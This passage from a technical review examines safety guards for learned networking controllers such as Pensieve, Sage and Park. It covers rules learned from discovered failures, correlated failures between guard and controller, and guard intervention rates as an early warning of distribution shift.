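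Each of the four groups in the full replay contained 192 traces, so a patch could pass with one severe session. One in 192 is compatible with a true rate of severe sessions of up to about 2.5%. The published results also appear to come from the same traces used to decide which patches to accept, which would make the patches look better than they are.

For robust MPC, SafeLink-Agent's patches reduced severe sessions from 45 to 7 out of 1,734 and lowered the score by 1.7%. A single cautious setting for all traces reduced them to 4 and lowered the score by 2.4%. An operator who cares most about severe stalls could reasonably use the cautious setting and avoid the added complexity of the patches.

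### Rules from discovered failures

Hè and colleagues build ReGuard's guard, which doesn't forecast capacity, from the failures their search found. They compare the learned controller's decisions with the reference controller's and label each situation with one of three instructions: leave the action alone, back off, or push harder. A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that predict the label.

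One rule for Park, the load balancer, applies when a small job arrives, slow server 1 is carrying extra work, fast server 9 would still be lightly loaded after taking the job, and the load across the cluster is uneven. "Small" and "lightly loaded" mean at or below the 25th percentile in normal operation. Other rules limit which servers Park may use, and Park chooses among those based on its preferences.

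The guard corrects Pensieve in a similar way. The rules set a minimum and a maximum safe bitrate, and if Pensieve selects a bitrate outside that range, the guard replaces it with the bitrate inside the range that Pensieve scores highest. For Sage, the congestion controller, the guard raises or lowers the sending rate by a fixed step.

The first set of rules removed 85% of the performance gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park on held-out scenarios from the same search. It also narrowed the gap under normal conditions by 19% to 36%. Pensieve's 85% again comes mostly from links too slow to play any video.

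Hè and colleagues also retrained the controllers on difficult scenarios. Retraining changes weights that the network uses in every situation, so improving performance in one condition can worsen it in others. In the worst cases, retraining widened the gap under normal conditions by 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about 15 times for Sage.

The evidence that retraining can seriously harm normal performance comes mainly from Sage. Its normal gap was 1.7%, and 15 times that is about 25%. Park's was only 0.3%, so an 81% increase would bring it to about 0.5%, which an operator might not notice.

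Fixing one failure can reveal another, so the team repeated the search on the guarded controllers and learned new rules from all the failures found so far. After three rounds, the average gap had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8% for Sage, from 33.5% to 2.4% for Park, and from about 69,000 points to 17 for Pensieve. The results are encouraging, provided the search was as thorough in the later rounds.

An engineer can read these rules before deploying them, which is an advantage over retraining. A readable rule can still cause harm. For example, the rule "push harder" helps Sage on a link that loses packets at random, but on a crowded link it could take capacity from other senders. Hè and colleagues left fairness between senders to future work, so their tests would not show this.

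### When the guard and the controller are wrong together

A guard helps only if it is right when the controller is wrong. The chance of a failure that gets past both is

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{dangerous request}) \times P(\text{guard misses it} \mid \text{dangerous request}).$$

Testing a guard on randomly chosen requests can underestimate how often it will miss the controller's dangerous ones. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous request in 2% of sessions, when recent downloads have been fast and the link is about to slow down. If the guard's forecast relies on the same downloads, it could miss 70% of those requests, and 1.4% of sessions would fail. Engineers who found that the guard missed 10% of dangerous requests in a random sample might have expected failures in only 0.2% of sessions.

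SafeSABR's forecast was usually too high in the slowest samples. The controller and the guard may also fail in some of the same cases. In the ablation, risk-aware training alone left 60% of the severe stalls, and the guard alone left 34%. If their effects were independent, using both would have reduced the severe-stall rate to 5.8%, but Xie and colleagues measured 7.2%. With only 79 traces, that difference could be due to chance.

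ReGuard's rules have a similar limit because they use only the controller's current inputs. They can correct Pensieve when it ignores a run of slow downloads, but they can't distinguish the two satellite viewers. That case needs a guard with information the controller lacks. Engineers should also measure the guard's miss rate on the dangerous requests that the controller actually makes, since a test on random requests can make the guard look much safer than it is.

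### Intervention rate as an early warning

Operators can record every time the guard changes a request. The share of requests it changes helps them detect distribution shift, a difference between training and service conditions, because these changes are much more common than severe stalls.

Suppose a new group of viewers doubles the severe-stall rate, from 1% to 2%, and the average number of interventions per session, from two to four. The standard deviation between sessions also doubles, from four interventions to eight. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, an operator would need about 800 independent sessions to detect the rise in severe stalls, but only about 45 for the rise in interventions. The operator should also track the rate separately for each region and connection type.

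More general methods of detecting change have done poorly on real workloads. Hamadanian and colleagues tested one that learns how the system normally responds and reports a change when its predictions fail. With its default settings, it started hundreds of new models. Even after tuning, it failed on a workload that changed gradually and on one that changed too quickly. Grouping the workload by the arrival rate and size of jobs worked better.

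The published tests measured how often the guards intervened, but not whether a rise in interventions comes before a rise in severe stalls. The intervention rate can also rise for other reasons, such as a more cautious forecast after an update or a new video format with larger chunks.

A steady or falling intervention rate can be misleading too. If the forecast becomes too optimistic, the guard intervenes less often while stalls become more common. Operators can detect this by comparing each forecast with the speed of the download that followed. They should also record the controller's original requests, because a guard can keep stalls rare for months while the controller's own decisions get worse.
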